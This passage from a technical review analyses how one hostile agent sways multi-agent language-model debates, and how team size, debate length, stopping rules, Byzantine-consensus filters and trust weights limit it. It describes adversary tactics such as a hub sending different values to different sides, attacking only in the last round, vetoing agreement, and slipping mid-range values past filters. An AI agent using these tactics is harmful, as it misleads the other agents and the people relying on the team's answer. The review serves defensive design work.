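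That conclusion is too strong for such a small range of sizes. If the members were very open ($\psi$ = 0.9), growing the team from three members to six would lower the settled pull only from 0.82 to 0.64, which would be easy to miss. At $\psi$ = 0.5, it would fall from 0.33 to 0.17. The results are consistent with extra members diluting the adversary's vote but hardly diluting its arguments. The choice of model also made a large difference. In teams of three on the same benchmark, the majority's accuracy fell by 26 points during the debate with GPT-3.5 and rose by 3 points with GPT-4o.

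Abedini and colleagues ran the most direct test with recent models. They repeated their comparison of the attacker's three positions in teams of four to eight members. The attacker was highly persuasive, and the honest members were set to medium persuasiveness and stubbornness. After ten rounds, the attack success rate was generally lower in larger teams across five model families. As the pull formulas predict, the benefit was greatest where the attacker's position was already weak, and an attacker at the hub kept most of its advantage.

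The size of the benefit is hard to judge, partly because most of the models already had low attack success rates, which left little room for improvement. In complete graphs of six with the same medium settings, Ministral 3 14B had an average attack success rate of 0.66, while the other five models averaged 0.12. Changing the model could therefore affect the rate far more than adding two members.

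The set of questions also changed with team size. A question counted only if every honest member got it right when no attacker was present, which meant seven members in a team of eight but three in a team of four. The questions counted for larger teams were therefore probably slightly easier, which could explain why those teams did somewhat better even with a hostile hub, where the equations predict no improvement.

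### Diluting the expert along with the adversary

The averaging that weakens an adversary also weakens a member that knows more than the others. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects with exercises that psychologists use on human groups. The team ranks 15 items by their value for survival, in one exercise after a crash landing on the Moon and in another after a fire on a yacht. Its error is the total distance between each item's place in its ranking and in an expert ranking. The members ran on Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both 2024 models, and held four rounds of discussion.

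In the adversary experiment, one member received the worst possible ranking and instructions to make the team do badly. The adversary did little damage at any team size. Pappu and colleagues suggest that members protect the team by compromising, which dilutes an extreme view.

This is weak evidence that numbers protect a team, because if they did, the adversary should have done visibly more damage in the smaller teams. The members may have rejected the adversary's ranking because it was obviously wrong. A ranking that is as wrong as possible puts oxygen in the bottom half of the list of items for the Moon, an error a language model can detect without help from its peers. An adversary that moved two or three items by a few places might have had more influence. The researchers also ran each condition only three times, too few to detect a modest effect.

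The expert experiment gives clearer results. One member of a team of two, four or eight received the reasoning behind the expert ranking. Teams made larger errors than the expert alone, and the gap grew with team size in both survival exercises and in a third exercise about choosing a student president (correlations of 0.32 to 0.59). The gap grew even when members knew who the expert was. Teams of four with this knowledge still made errors 59% to 82% larger than the expert working alone.

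In one Moon discussion, the expert explained that a portable heater was of little use because the crew was on the sunlit side and the spacesuits controlled their own temperature. Another member acknowledged these points but proposed moving the heater up to eighth place as a compromise. Pappu and colleagues had a language model label such compromises in the transcripts, and two people who checked a sample agreed with 94% of its labels. On the Moon and student-president exercises, the teams that compromised most fell furthest behind their experts.

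The pull formula implies the same thing, because pull depends on how much weight a member gets, not on whether that member is right. An expert that never changes its mind has the same pull as an adversary would in its place. At $\psi$ = 0.5 in a complete graph, that pull is one half in a team of two and one eighth in a team of eight, and an expert that compromises has less. Adding members of average ability therefore suits a task where most of them can find the answer alone and one might be hostile, but it is a poor choice when one member has a document that the others haven't read.

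### Adding a member or replacing one

A new member may also contribute something the existing members don't. *Heterogeneous LLM Debate Under Adversarial Peers* (Nilayam, Ramanna and colleagues, 2026) describes an honest member from another model family as an "added" peer. However, every team had three members, so the newcomer replaced an honest member. The adversary always held a third of the seats, so the experiment tests the effect of changing the honest members' model families, not their number.

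The flip rate measures how often honest members abandoned right answers. Among the questions that every honest member answered correctly at the start, it is the share on which at least one of them was wrong after five rounds.

| Original model and questions | No adversary | Adversary and two honest copies | Adversary, one honest copy and gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, competition mathematics | 13.6% | 30.8% | 6.1% |
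| GPT-4.1, competition mathematics | 8.7% | 9.1% | 5.4% |
| GPT-4.1, university science | 0.4% | 7.3% | 2.6% |

Bringing in a different model lowered the flip rate every time, but the rate in the last column includes the new model as one of the honest members. If that model rarely abandons a right answer, the rate falls even if its neighbour is just as likely to flip as before.

With two honest Llama copies, at least one flipped on 30.8% of questions, so each flipped on at least 15.4% on average. With the newcomer present, the remaining copy flipped on at most 6.1%, so it did become steadier, unless the questions that both models answered correctly at the start were easier. With GPT-4.1 on mathematics, the same reasoning gives at least 4.6% per copy before the change and at most 5.4% after it, so the newcomer's own steadiness could explain the whole improvement.

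The newcomer could also be the adversary. In teams with no other adversary, three Llama copies had a final accuracy of 42% on the mathematics questions. Replacing one of them with an honest gpt-oss-120b raised the honest members' accuracy to 71%, while replacing one with a hostile gpt-oss-120b lowered it to 22%. Because the swap gains 29 points if the newcomer is honest and loses 20 if it is hostile, it raises accuracy on average as long as the chance of hostility is below 29/49, or 59%. The 59% is a generous estimate because the 71% includes the newcomer's own answers.

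Nilayam and colleagues base their break-even point on the share of changed answers that end up wrong, which gives 98% for the same teams. That measure hides most of the harm because the Llama copies changed few answers among themselves, and almost all of those changes were already for the worse, so adding an adversary could hardly raise the share.

Every member a designer adds carries the same risk of being compromised. If that risk is 5%, a team of four contains at least one adversary 19% of the time and a team of twenty 64% of the time. Adding members also does little to dilute adversaries' influence if their number grows in proportion to the team. In a complete graph at $\psi$ = 0.5, two adversaries pushing the same claim in a team of twenty have a combined pull of 0.095, and one adversary in a team of ten has a pull of 0.10. Extra members dilute an adversary only if they are less likely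 to be hostile than the existing members, or if they would be hostile in different ways.

### When a larger team is more vulnerable

The published version of *NetSafe* concludes that larger systems are more vulnerable, which seems to contradict the dilution results. The five-graph comparison can't support that conclusion, because every team in it had six members. Whether larger teams are more vulnerable depends on how the graph grows and on what the researcher measures.

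In a wheel, the graph with the worst results in *NetSafe*, each honest member hears the hub and two neighbours, however many members there are. With equal attention, a hostile hub's pull is

$$p=\frac{\psi}{3-2\psi},$$

which is 0.25 at $\psi$ = 0.5 for a wheel of any size with at least three honest members. The average member of a larger wheel is as exposed as before, and there are more such members to mislead.

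Larger teams look worse, even in a complete graph, when harm is measured as a total instead of an average. At $\psi$ = 0.9, the pull falls from 0.75 in a team of four to 0.32 in a team of twenty, but the pull multiplied by the number of honest members rises from 2.3 to 6.1. This total never falls as the team grows, though it can't exceed $K$, which is 9. The average is the right measure for a team that votes on one answer, while the total matters more if members act on their own answers.

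Berdoz and colleagues found a different problem with size. Their agents had to agree on a number between 0 and 50 that carried no reward, so no answer was right. Each honest agent started with a random number, heard everyone and could revise its proposal for up to 50 rounds. The discussion ended when two thirds of the agents voted to stop. The result counted as a valid agreement only if all honest agents then held the same number and one of them had started with it.

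Without any adversary, the rate of valid agreement fell from 46.6% in teams of four to 33.3% in teams of sixteen. These figures average over two models, and the difference between the models was much larger, with rates of 15.8% for Qwen3-8B and 67.4% for Qwen3-14B. The test becomes stricter as the team grows, because a single agent with a different number prevents valid agreement. If each agent independently had an 83% chance of ending on the group's number, four agents would agree 47% of the time and sixteen only 5%. The teams of sixteen agreed far more often than that, so their agents were coordinating, though not well enough to make up for the stricter test.

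Berdoz and colleagues' experiments with adversaries don't test dilution either, because they added one to four adversaries to a fixed group of eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. Agreement became less common, but the teams rarely settled on an invalid result. In most failures, the discussion ran out of time.

The adversaries had instructions to prevent agreement, not to promote a particular number, and the stopping rule helped them. With one adversary, six of the nine agents had to vote to stop, so two of the eight honest agents could hesitate without blocking the decision. With four adversaries, eight of the twelve had to vote to stop, so if the adversaries refused, every honest agent had to agree.

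A team that needs unanimous agreement gets more fragile as it grows, even if each member is harder to persuade. A majority vote at a fixed round avoids this problem because a few members that disagree can't delay it, but some verdicts will leave a minority unconvinced.

### How many honest members to add

The pull formula for a complete graph gives the number of honest members that keeps the pull at or below a target $p$:

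$$H\ge K\,\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

For a target of 0.10, this is nine times $K$.

| Peer susceptibility ψ | Honest members needed | Two-way channels in the complete graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 3 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 9 | 45 |
| 0.8 | 36 | 666 |
| 0.9 | 81 | 3,321 |
| 0.95 | 171 | 14,706 |

Measurements by He and colleagues implied a $\psi$ of 0.77 to 0.97 for agents discussing an invented person, which would require between about 30 and 290 honest members. Adding members is therefore a practical defence only if agents keep some attachment to their own first answer, because otherwise the team would need a very large number of honest members. Lowering $\psi$ from 0.9 to 0.5, for instance with a prompt that ties each member to its own calculation, would reduce the pull as much as adding 72 members.

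Voting on the opening answers takes even fewer resources and needs no channels between members. In a team of nine with one adversary, if the other eight are each right 80% of the time and err independently, the majority is right 94% of the time. Storing the opening answers can help to expose a bad hub, and it also lets the team see when discussion has overturned a large opening majority, as it did with petFood. The team can then check the answer before acting on it.

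## How many rounds to allow

A team can vote on its opening answers without any discussion. Each round of discussion gives mistaken honest members another chance to find their error, but it also lets the adversary repeat its claim. Whether an extra round helps depends partly on how many members were right at the start.

Suppose that in every round, an honest member with a wrong answer becomes right with probability $c$, and one with a right answer becomes wrong with probability $e$. The share of honest members that are right then moves towards

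$$\frac{c}{c+e}.$$

With $c$ = 0.3 and $e$ = 0.1, this share is 75%. A team that starts at 60% rises to 66% after one round and 70% after two, while a team that starts at 90% falls to 84% and then 80%. An adversary raises $e$ and probably lowers $c$, which reduces the share, so more teams start above it and lose accuracy with every round.

### The pull after each round

The Friedkin-Johnsen equations show how quickly the adversary's pull builds up. Take a complete graph of six with equal attention, where the adversary stays at 1 and the honest members start at 0. Suppose also that members keep no weight on their previous opinion ($\alpha$ = 0). In each round, an honest member gives weight $1-\psi$ to its starting view and $\psi$ to its peers, so that

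$$x(t+1)=\psi\,[\,0.2+0.8\,x(t)\,],\qquad x(t)=p\,[\,1-(0.8\,\psi)^t\,],$$

where $p$ is the settled pull. With $\psi$ = 0.5, the honest members move to 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 in round 1. In round 2, they also read honest peers that have moved to 0.10, which takes them to 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.08) = 0.14.

| Peer susceptibility ψ | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 5 | Round 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
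| 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.40 | 0.52 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.49 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 1 |

Extra rounds matter most in teams that yield easily. At $\psi$ = 0.5, the pull reaches 94% of its limit by round 3, so a short debate offers little protection. At $\psi$ = 0.9, stopping after one round keeps the pull at 0.18, about what a team with $\psi$ = 0.5 would reach if it debated indefinitely.

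The adversary contributes the same $0.2\,\psi$ in every round, so all the growth after round 1 comes from honest members that have already moved towards it. The adversary must still keep repeating its claim, or the honest members would drift back.

At $\psi$ = 0.9, each extra round also lets the adversary overturn a more confident team. If all honest members start with a 30% belief in the false answer, their belief passes 50% and they switch to that answer in round 2. They switch in round 3 if they start at 20%, in round 4 if they start at 10%, and in round 5 if they start at 0%. In each case, the vote changes from 5–1 for the right answer to 6–0 for the wrong one.

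### Experiments with longer debates

In their 2024 experiments on TruthfulQA, Amayuelas and colleagues ran debates of one to nine rounds with two honest members and one adversary. They counted the opening answers as a round, so the longest debates had eight exchanges. More rounds often lowered the majority's accuracy. Honest members who had adopted the wrong answer did not switch back, so $c$ in the calculation above is close to zero for persuaded members.

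A team of three is a severe test, because the adversary has a majority once it persuades one honest member. The effect also depended on the model. Over three rounds on TruthfulQA, the share of honest members' answers that matched the adversary's rose by 40 percentage points with GPT-3.5 and fell by 10 with GPT-4o. The GPT-4o members moved away from the adversary on all four sets of questions, although the majority's accuracy fell by about six points on two of them.

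In Jamshidi's results with newer models, the share of claims that were false kept rising in both attacks, even though "false adoption" fell. With two compromised agents out of six and no defence, false adoption fell from 0.117 in round 1 to 0.086 in round 2. With one compromised agent, it fell from 0.183 to 0.150. In a separate test of debate length, the share of false claims rose from 0.082 after one round to 0.161 after ten, while accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.762.

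Both trends are possible if false adoption measures how readily members take up false claims in a given round. In the pull table for $\psi$ = 0.9, pull rises by 0.18 in round 1, 0.13 in round 2 and 0.09 in round 3, so the total grows by less each round. A fall in new adoptions is therefore no reason to let a debate continue. The paper is inconsistent here too, since a second table gives 0.094 instead of 0.086 for the same measurement.

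In *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025), teams of three or four agents with no adversary solved logic puzzles in which each character always tells the truth, always lies or may do either. A second pass through the puzzle made no clear difference. It was associated with a gain of 1.9 percentage points in the share of characters identified correctly, but the standard error was 1.5 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from a loss of one point to a gain of five. One pass was already a long debate, because the agents discussed each character separately and could revise their answers after each discussion.

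Wu and colleagues also recorded how agents' answers changed during these discussions, which suggests why extra rounds achieved so little. Agents that began in a correct majority ended with the right answer more than 97% of the time. Agents that began in a wrong majority recovered in 34.4% of cases with Gemini 2.5 Flash and in only 3.6% with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. If an adversary has already persuaded a majority, further rounds are unlikely to reverse this, especially with a weak model.

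### When more time does not produce agreement

In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) tested whether teams fail to agree because they run out of rounds. Fifteen honest agents running on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from 2024, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50. Every agent saw all the proposals from the previous round. Adversarial agents tried to split the group, some by pushing for low numbers and others for high ones. Each cell of the table shows how often all the honest agents ended on the same number in ten runs.

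| Rounds | No adversary | 2 adversaries | 6 adversaries | 9 adversaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 70% | 40% | 0% | 10% |
| 20 | 80% | 70% | 0% | 0% |
| 30 | 90% | 20% | 0% | 0% |

Tripling the number of rounds did not help teams with six or nine adversaries reach agreement. All 30 runs with six adversaries failed, so the true success rate is probably below 10%. With two adversaries, the success rate rose and then fell as rounds were added, but ten runs are too few to show whether the number of rounds had any effect.

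In classical theory, a procedure can guarantee exact agreement in a complete graph with $B$ adversaries only if the team has at least $3B+1$ members and the procedure runs for at least $B+1$ rounds. The team with six adversaries had 21 members, two more than the minimum, and even its shortest debate exceeded the required seven rounds. The team therefore had enough members and rounds, but no reliable procedure for combining the proposals. Discarding extreme proposals before the agents read them raised agreement to nearly 100%.

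This experiment is weaker evidence about how one adversary affects a team that answers questions. Members had no right answer to find, no run had exactly one adversary, and a run counted as a failure if any honest agent had a different number.

### Stopping after a fixed number of rounds

*Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) notes that earlier systems usually fixed the length of a debate in advance, at two rounds in Du and colleagues' work and three to five in later work. An adversary can't prolong such a debate, and can't block its verdict if the software takes a majority vote at the end.

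An adversary that knows which round is last can cooperate until then and introduce its false claim when nobody has time to reply. In a three-round debate with $\psi$ = 0.9, an adversary that shared the honest members' opinion until its final message would have a pull of 0.18, compared with 0.40 if it had argued throughout. The late attack is weaker in the equations, but it leaves no earlier false answers for the others to notice.

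Anand and Pappas's prompts gave every agent, including the adversaries, the numbers of the current round and the final round. A designer can leave this information out, or have the software pick the final round at random from a short range. The software can also ignore arguments that first appear in the final round, although this would exclude late corrections too.

### Stopping on agreement

Ending the debate when all members agree saves rounds on easy questions, but it lets a stubborn adversary prevent agreement on the right answer. Because the adversary never accepts the right answer, the team either agrees on the adversary's false answer or debates until it reaches a time limit.

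Requiring fewer matching answers removes the veto but still favours the adversary. If the debate ends when four of six answers match, four honest members must agree on the right answer to end it, but only three need to accept the false one because the adversary supplies the fourth matching answer.

In Berdoz and colleagues' experiments, the adversaries' instructions described two ways to abuse the two-thirds vote to stop. They could vote to continue until time ran out, which was the more common failure, or vote to stop while the honest agents still held different numbers. Warning honest agents about possible adversaries delayed decisions even when none were present. The Qwen3-14B teams reached valid agreement in 75.4% of runs without the warning and 59.1% with it, and took about half as long without it.

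Agents can agree on a wrong answer even without an adversary. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, had Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B answer 4,158 multiple-choice test questions, with three exchanges after the opening answers. The models disagreed at first on 1,963 questions, and they ended up all agreeing on a wrong answer for 23.9% of these. The rate was 34.8% for law and 12.1% for mathematics.

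When the opening answers matched, the models ended up unanimously wrong on only about 5% of questions, according to the paper's counts. Part of the difference must come from disputed questions being harder. Still, agreement before discussion is better evidence than agreement reached through it, because the members have not yet had a chance to persuade each other. Software that stops when the members agree should therefore record whether they agreed before or through discussion.

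Running more rounds is a poor way to test an agreement. In *Completing Missing Annotation* (2026), agents debated whether documents were relevant to a search query. The researchers continued 651 debates that had ended in agreement after round 1, and 96% of those agreements held through round 2. When a case was still unclear after two rounds, further discussion tended to push the agents towards wrongly calling the document irrelevant.

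### Stopping when answers are stable

Another rule ends the debate when little changes from one round to the next, even if members still disagree. *SMADE-IE* (2026), a system that extracts information from text, stops when one candidate answer has a clear lead or when its estimates barely move between rounds. Under this rule, a member can't prolong the debate just by repeating a dissenting answer, because that answer doesn't change. It can still do so by changing its answer every round, if the software counts those changes, or by raising new objections that keep the honest members revising their answers.

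The rule can also give the longest debates to the teams that long debates harm most. Suppose the software stops the debate when the average honest opinion moves by less than 0.05 in a round. In the six-member complete graph at $\psi$ = 0.5, the debate stops in round 2, when the pull is 0.14. At $\psi$ = 0.9, opinions keep moving because the adversary is still persuading members, so the debate stops only in round 5, when the pull has reached 0.52.

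If the software checked for changes in answers instead of probabilities, it would stop this debate much sooner. Honest members that start with a 30% belief in the false answer don't change their answers in round 1, so the software would stop the debate then, one round before they all switch. In a sparse graph, answers can also stay the same for a round because a correction has not arrived yet.

Some systems use a separate agent to help decide when to stop. In *Sequential Consensus for Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a judge scores how closely the members agree after each round, and a statistical test on the scores determines whether to stop. The paper presents this as a way to save computation, not to improve answers. *Meta-Moderator* (2026) trains an agent both to decide when to stop and to choose the final answer. With Llama 3.1 8B debaters, accuracy averaged 57.3% over five tests. It averaged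 52.3% when the moderator only decided when to stop and a majority vote chose the answer, and 51.9% when the moderator only chose the answer after a fixed three rounds.

The experiments on stable answers and separate judges did not include an adversary. An agent that decides when to stop the debate also has much of a hub's power because, if compromised, it could end the debate as soon as the false answer is ahead.

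### Stopping without an answer

A debate can also end by sending the question to a person. Wang, Xie and colleagues average the probabilities that members state for each option and keep every option whose average is above a threshold. They set the threshold using questions with known answers, so that they keep the right option about 95% of the time. If only one option remains, the system acts on it. Otherwise, it asks a person.

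After the last round, this rule flagged 81.9% of the unanimous wrong answers, but also 31.9% of the unanimous right ones. A simpler rule, requiring an average probability of at least 0.95 for the leading option, did about as well, flagging 79.4% of the wrong answers and 26.8% of the right ones.

One adversary could easily stall this simpler rule. In a team of three, an adversary that gives the right answer a probability of zero keeps the average at or below two thirds, so every question the other two answer correctly goes to a person. Getting the system to act on a false answer is much harder, because the two honest members would need to give that answer an average probability of at least 0.925. A designer who prefers delays to errors may accept this if someone has time to review the questions.

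### Setting a limit

A designer who has measured $\psi$ can calculate the longest debate that keeps the pull acceptable. In the six-member complete graph at $\psi$ = 0.9, a limit of 0.35 on the pull allows two rounds, and a limit of 0.20 allows one. At $\psi$ = 0.5, the pull never passes 0.17, so the designer should choose the number of rounds based on cost and accuracy. Members that give some weight to their previous opinion change it more slowly, so they can safely debate for more rounds.

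Some questions need no discussion, but if the software skips the debate only when the opening answers are unanimous, an adversary can force a debate every time by dissenting. In a team of six, the software could instead accept any answer that five members give at the start. If the five honest members are each right 80% of the time and err independently, they all start with the right answer on 33% of questions, and the team skips the debate. An adversary could get a false answer accepted this way on fewer than 1% of questions, since at least four honest members would have to start with the same mistake. The rule would have kept the right tool in the petFood example. It would also override a lone dissenter that was right, so it suits questions where no member has information that the others lack.

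## Redundant channels, filters and trust weights

Software that stores and counts the opening answers protects a team only if everyone trusts that software. Agents that belong to different companies may have no software they all trust, so they have to reach agreement through messages that an adversary may write or pass on. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes this situation for computers, and later work established which communication graphs let the honest members agree no matter what the adversary does.

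### Four members and three independent routes

Khan, Naqvi and Vaidya (2019), in *Exact Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model*, restate the classical result for machines that work in fixed rounds. A procedure can guarantee agreement despite $B$ adversaries if, and only if,

$$N\ge 3B+1\qquad\text{and}\qquad \kappa\ge 2B+1.$$

Here $N$ is the number of members and $\kappa$ is the graph's connectivity, the number of routes between any two members that share no other member. The second condition means that removing any $2B$ members leaves the graph connected. Tolerating one adversary therefore requires at least four members, with three independent routes between any two of them.

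Three members are too few because an adversary can lie about what others told it. Suppose A sends 595 to C and D, and D then tells C that it received 385 from A. C can't tell whether D is misreporting A's answer or A sent them different answers. A fourth member that also heard from A can help C determine which happened.

If a message travels by three independent routes, one adversary can alter it on only one of them, and the receiver can accept the version that arrives twice. With two routes, the receiver may get two different versions and have no way to tell which is correct. In the gems example, D's rebuttal could reach A only through E, the adversary, or through C and B. Every ring has this weakness because it has only two routes between any two members. Chains, stars and trees are weaker still because they have only one.

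Sparsity therefore slows the spread of a lie but also removes the routes by which other members could expose it. Giving each member three neighbours is enough to fix this if the channels are well placed, so the graph doesn't have to be dense. A team of six needs nine of its 15 possible channels, and a team of twenty needs 30 of 190.

Redundant routes help only if members compare the copies of each message they receive. The wheel in *NetSafe* has three independent routes between any two members, yet its members lost the most accuracy because they were debating instead of comparing copies. The guarantee also ensures only that all honest members end with the same answer and that at least one of them started with it, so a team could still settle on an honest member's mistake.

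### Sending every neighbour the same message

The classical conditions assume that an adversary can tell different neighbours different things. Khan and colleagues show that a ring is enough to tolerate one adversary if each member has to send the same messages to all its neighbours.

1. The message travels both ways round, through 2 and 3 and through 5.
2. If 3 alters it, 4 receives two versions. But 2 is also 3's neighbour, so it hears the altered message too and reports this to 1.
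3. Member 1 can't tell whether 3 altered the message or 2 is making a false accusation. Either way, the adversary is 2 or 3, so 5 must be honest, and 1 can rely on anything that 4 sends it through 5.

In general, each member then needs at least $2B$ neighbours, and the graph needs a connectivity of at least $\lfloor 3B/2\rfloor+1$. For one adversary, each member needs two neighbours, and every pair of members needs two separate routes between them. Even three fully connected members meet these conditions, but chains, stars and trees fail because some of their members have only one neighbour.

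Most agent teams could easily meet this requirement by having the software that delivers messages send the same text to every neighbour. The software also has to run the team in fixed rounds. Without fixed rounds, an honest member can't wait for a message that may never come, and *Asynchronous Byzantine Consensus on Undirected Graphs under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) proves that the team again needs $3B+1$ members and a connectivity of $2B+1$. That holds even if the members' final values only have to be close to each other.

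### Dropping the highest and lowest numbers

Members who have to agree on a quantity can limit an adversary's influence without knowing which member is the adversary. Danny Dolev, Nancy Lynch and colleagues introduced the method in *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults* (1986). Suppose seven members estimate how many weeks a project will take. The six honest members say 20, 22, 23, 25, 26 and 28, and the adversary says 50.

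1. Sort the numbers: 20, 22, 23, 25, 26, 28, 50.
2. Drop the $B$ highest and the $B$ lowest. With $B$ = 1, that removes 50 and 20.
3. Average the rest, which gives 24.8.

The honest members' average is 24, and the plain average of all seven numbers is 27.7. If the adversary says 0 instead, the filtered average is 23.2. The adversary can therefore move the filtered average by at most 1.6 weeks, compared with 7.1 weeks for the plain average, if answers can range from 0 to 50. It can't push the filtered average outside the honest members' range, because the filter keeps its number only if there is an honest number on each side of it.

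Like averaging in a large team, the filter can silence an expert. If only one member has read the contract, which says 40 weeks, the filter discards the 40. The filter also works only on numbers. For a question such as the gems problem, software could filter the probabilities that members give to each answer, but it would also have to withhold the accompanying arguments. Otherwise, an adversary whose extreme probability was filtered out could still persuade the others with its argument.

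### When each member filters only what it hears

In a complete graph, every member filters the same list, but in other graphs each member filters only its neighbours' numbers and may discard the only one from another part of the team. For example, a team might have two groups of four, where every member hears the other three members of its own group and one member of the other group. There are then four independent routes between any two members, more than the classical conditions require for one adversary. If everyone in one group says 10 and everyone in the other says 40, a member of the first group hears 10, 10, 10 and 40. The filter drops the 40 and one 10, so the member stays at 10. Members of the second group stay at 40 for the same reason, so the two groups never agree, even though no adversary is present.

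*Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (2012) proved exactly which graphs avoid this. Whenever up to $B$ members are set aside and two separate groups are chosen from some or all of the rest, at least one member of one group must hear at least $B+1$ members outside its group, not counting those set aside. That member still has outside information after it drops the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest numbers.

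The table applies the three conditions to teams of six with one adversary.

| Graph | Channels | Independent routes | Can guarantee agreement | Can guarantee it with identical messages | Local filtering works |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chain, star or tree | 5 | 1 | No | No | No |
| Ring | 6 | 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Two groups of three, each member hearing the whole other group | 9 | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
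| Wheel | 10 | 3 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Complete graph | 15 | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The wheel fails the last test when the adversary is the hub. The hub can report 10 to the members on one side of the ring and 40 to those on the other, and each side will permanently keep the number it received. The two groups of three have one channel fewer than the wheel but pass the test, because no member hears more than three others and none is more central than the rest.

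Without a filter, that extra redundancy gives almost no protection against a persuader. At $\psi$ = 0.5 and with equal attention, the adversary's pull is 0.16 in the two groups of three, compared with 0.15 in the ring and 0.17 in the complete graph. Redundant channels help only if the members or the software compare what arrives through them.

### Filtering proposals from language models

Anand and Pappas tested how much of this theory holds for language-model agents. Their main experiment used the same task, complete graph and 15 honest agents as their test of longer debates, with 30 runs for each number of adversaries. With 15 honest agents, the classical conditions allow up to seven adversaries. Agreement became steadily rarer as they added adversaries, and it often failed with far fewer than seven.

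The researchers then had software remove the $B$ highest and $B$ lowest proposals before the honest agents read them. The agents still chose their next number themselves, but they now agreed in nearly 100% of runs. The filter kept working with more than seven adversaries, even though the theoretical guarantee no longer applies there.

That success is weak evidence for the theory because the adversaries, who weren't told about the filter, pushed for the very high or very low numbers that it removes. Anand and Pappas point out that a more sophisticated adversary could evade the filter by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' values. Such an adversary couldn't drag the team to an extreme, but it might keep the honest agents from agreeing on a single number.

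The filter also improved agreement when there were no adversaries. In one test, it always dropped six numbers from each end, and agreement without adversaries rose from 60% to 100%. Dropping 12 of 15 proposals leaves only the middle three, so every agent sees the same few similar numbers and has little to disagree about. The same setting also gave 100% agreement with two and four adversaries, which suggests that a designer can safely overestimate $B$ on a task like this.

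These extra tests had only ten runs per setting, and the unfiltered results varied widely. With two adversaries, they ranged from 10% to 70% across sets of runs at the same temperature (the setting that controls how random a model's output is). The gap between filtered and unfiltered teams is too large for this variation to explain, but smaller differences could be due to chance.

Filtering added little in a graph that was dense but not complete. Anand and Pappas checked every possible partition and found that their graph met the condition for local filtering with up to four adversaries. Within that range, the agents usually agreed even without a filter.

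Agents can agree on a number that none of them has a reason to prefer much more easily than they can resist a good argument for a false answer. In *Persuasion from Within*, an adversary trained to persuade remained effective against existing Byzantine defences, but training the honest agents on recorded attacks largely stopped the adversary.

### Scoring answers instead of sorting numbers

Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, adapted filtering to questions with right answers. Answers have no highest or lowest, so each member gives them scores and filters by those. The method, Self-Anchored Consensus, works as follows:

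1. Each member answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1.
2. It receives its neighbours' answers, solves the problem again and scores each answer for correctness.
3. From the answers that score below its own, it discards up to $F$ of the lowest, where $F$ is the largest number of unreliable neighbours it expects.
4. It reads the remaining answers with their scores, and keeps or revises its own.

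Steps 2 to 4 repeat in every round. The filter removes only low scores, so the graph condition is weaker than the one for numbers. For any two separate groups of members, at least one member of one group must have $F+1$ neighbours outside its group. A ring of four or more fails this even for $F$ = 1, because it contains two separate pairs of neighbours in which each member hears only one member outside its pair.

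Lee and colleagues compared their method with CP-WBFT, in which members rely on the confidence that each sender reports. The adversary always reported a confidence of 1.0. Most teams had four strong members, two weaker ones and one adversary, but on the HMMT-25 competition problems, four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol faced three adversaries. All teams ran for six rounds. The table gives results for complete graphs, in percent.

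| Questions and strong model | Honest majority right, senders' confidence | Honest majority right, receivers' scores | Strong members' accuracy before and after, receivers' scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 mathematics problems, GPT-4o mini | 49.0 | 78.0 | 81 to 78 |
| 30 commonsense questions, GPT-5 | 16.7 | 83.3 | 83 to 82 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 47.2 | 74.6 | 68 to 72 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0 | 76.7 | 74 to 67 |
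| HMMT-25, GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0 | 93.3 | 100 to 93 |

The comparison is convincing evidence that members shouldn't accept a sender's own account of its reliability, but weaker evidence that filtering makes discussion worthwhile. On four of the five sets, the strong members were slightly less accurate after six rounds than before discussion. On HMMT-25, all four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol started with the right answer to every problem, so a vote on the opening answers would have scored 100%. The weaker members often became more accurate, rising from 42% to 55% on MATH-500.

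The final round also made the method look better on the commonsense questions. The strong members' accuracy fell from 83% to 67% in round 1, stood at 70% in round 5 and returned to 83% in round 6. With 30 questions, some of this is noise, but stopping one round earlier would have shown a clear loss.

The adversary was also easy to detect. It sent a weak model's answer to an unrelated question, and it never adapted. A plausible argument with one hidden error would be a much harder test of the scoring. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of attack and that an overconfident member may give correct answers low scores and discard them. Every graph in their experiments met the robustness condition, so the results can't show whether the condition matters in practice.

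Scoring also requires more calls to a model. Seven members and six rounds take 91 calls, compared with 49 if the members only answer and revise. The method suits problems that members can check, such as mathematics. If they can't tell which answer is right, they will give higher scores to whatever sounds right to them, and a persuasive member will pass the filter.

### Trust weights as a softer change to the graph

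Software can also tell members how much to trust each sender instead of discarding messages. Low trust reduces the adversary's attention weight $w$ in the pull formulas, and a weight of zero has the same effect as removing the channel. In a complete graph of six at $\psi$ = 0.5, lowering $w$ from 0.20 to 0.05 cuts the pull from 0.17 to 0.05. A hostile hub's pull doesn't depend on $w$, so low trust could reduce it only by making the leaves rely more on their own views.

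Abedini and colleagues had the system's owner set the weights, using questions whose answers the owner already knew. The software attached the sender's weight to each message, and the prompt told members to treat these weights as the main factor in their decision. Members could neither see nor change the full list of weights. The researchers tried three versions:

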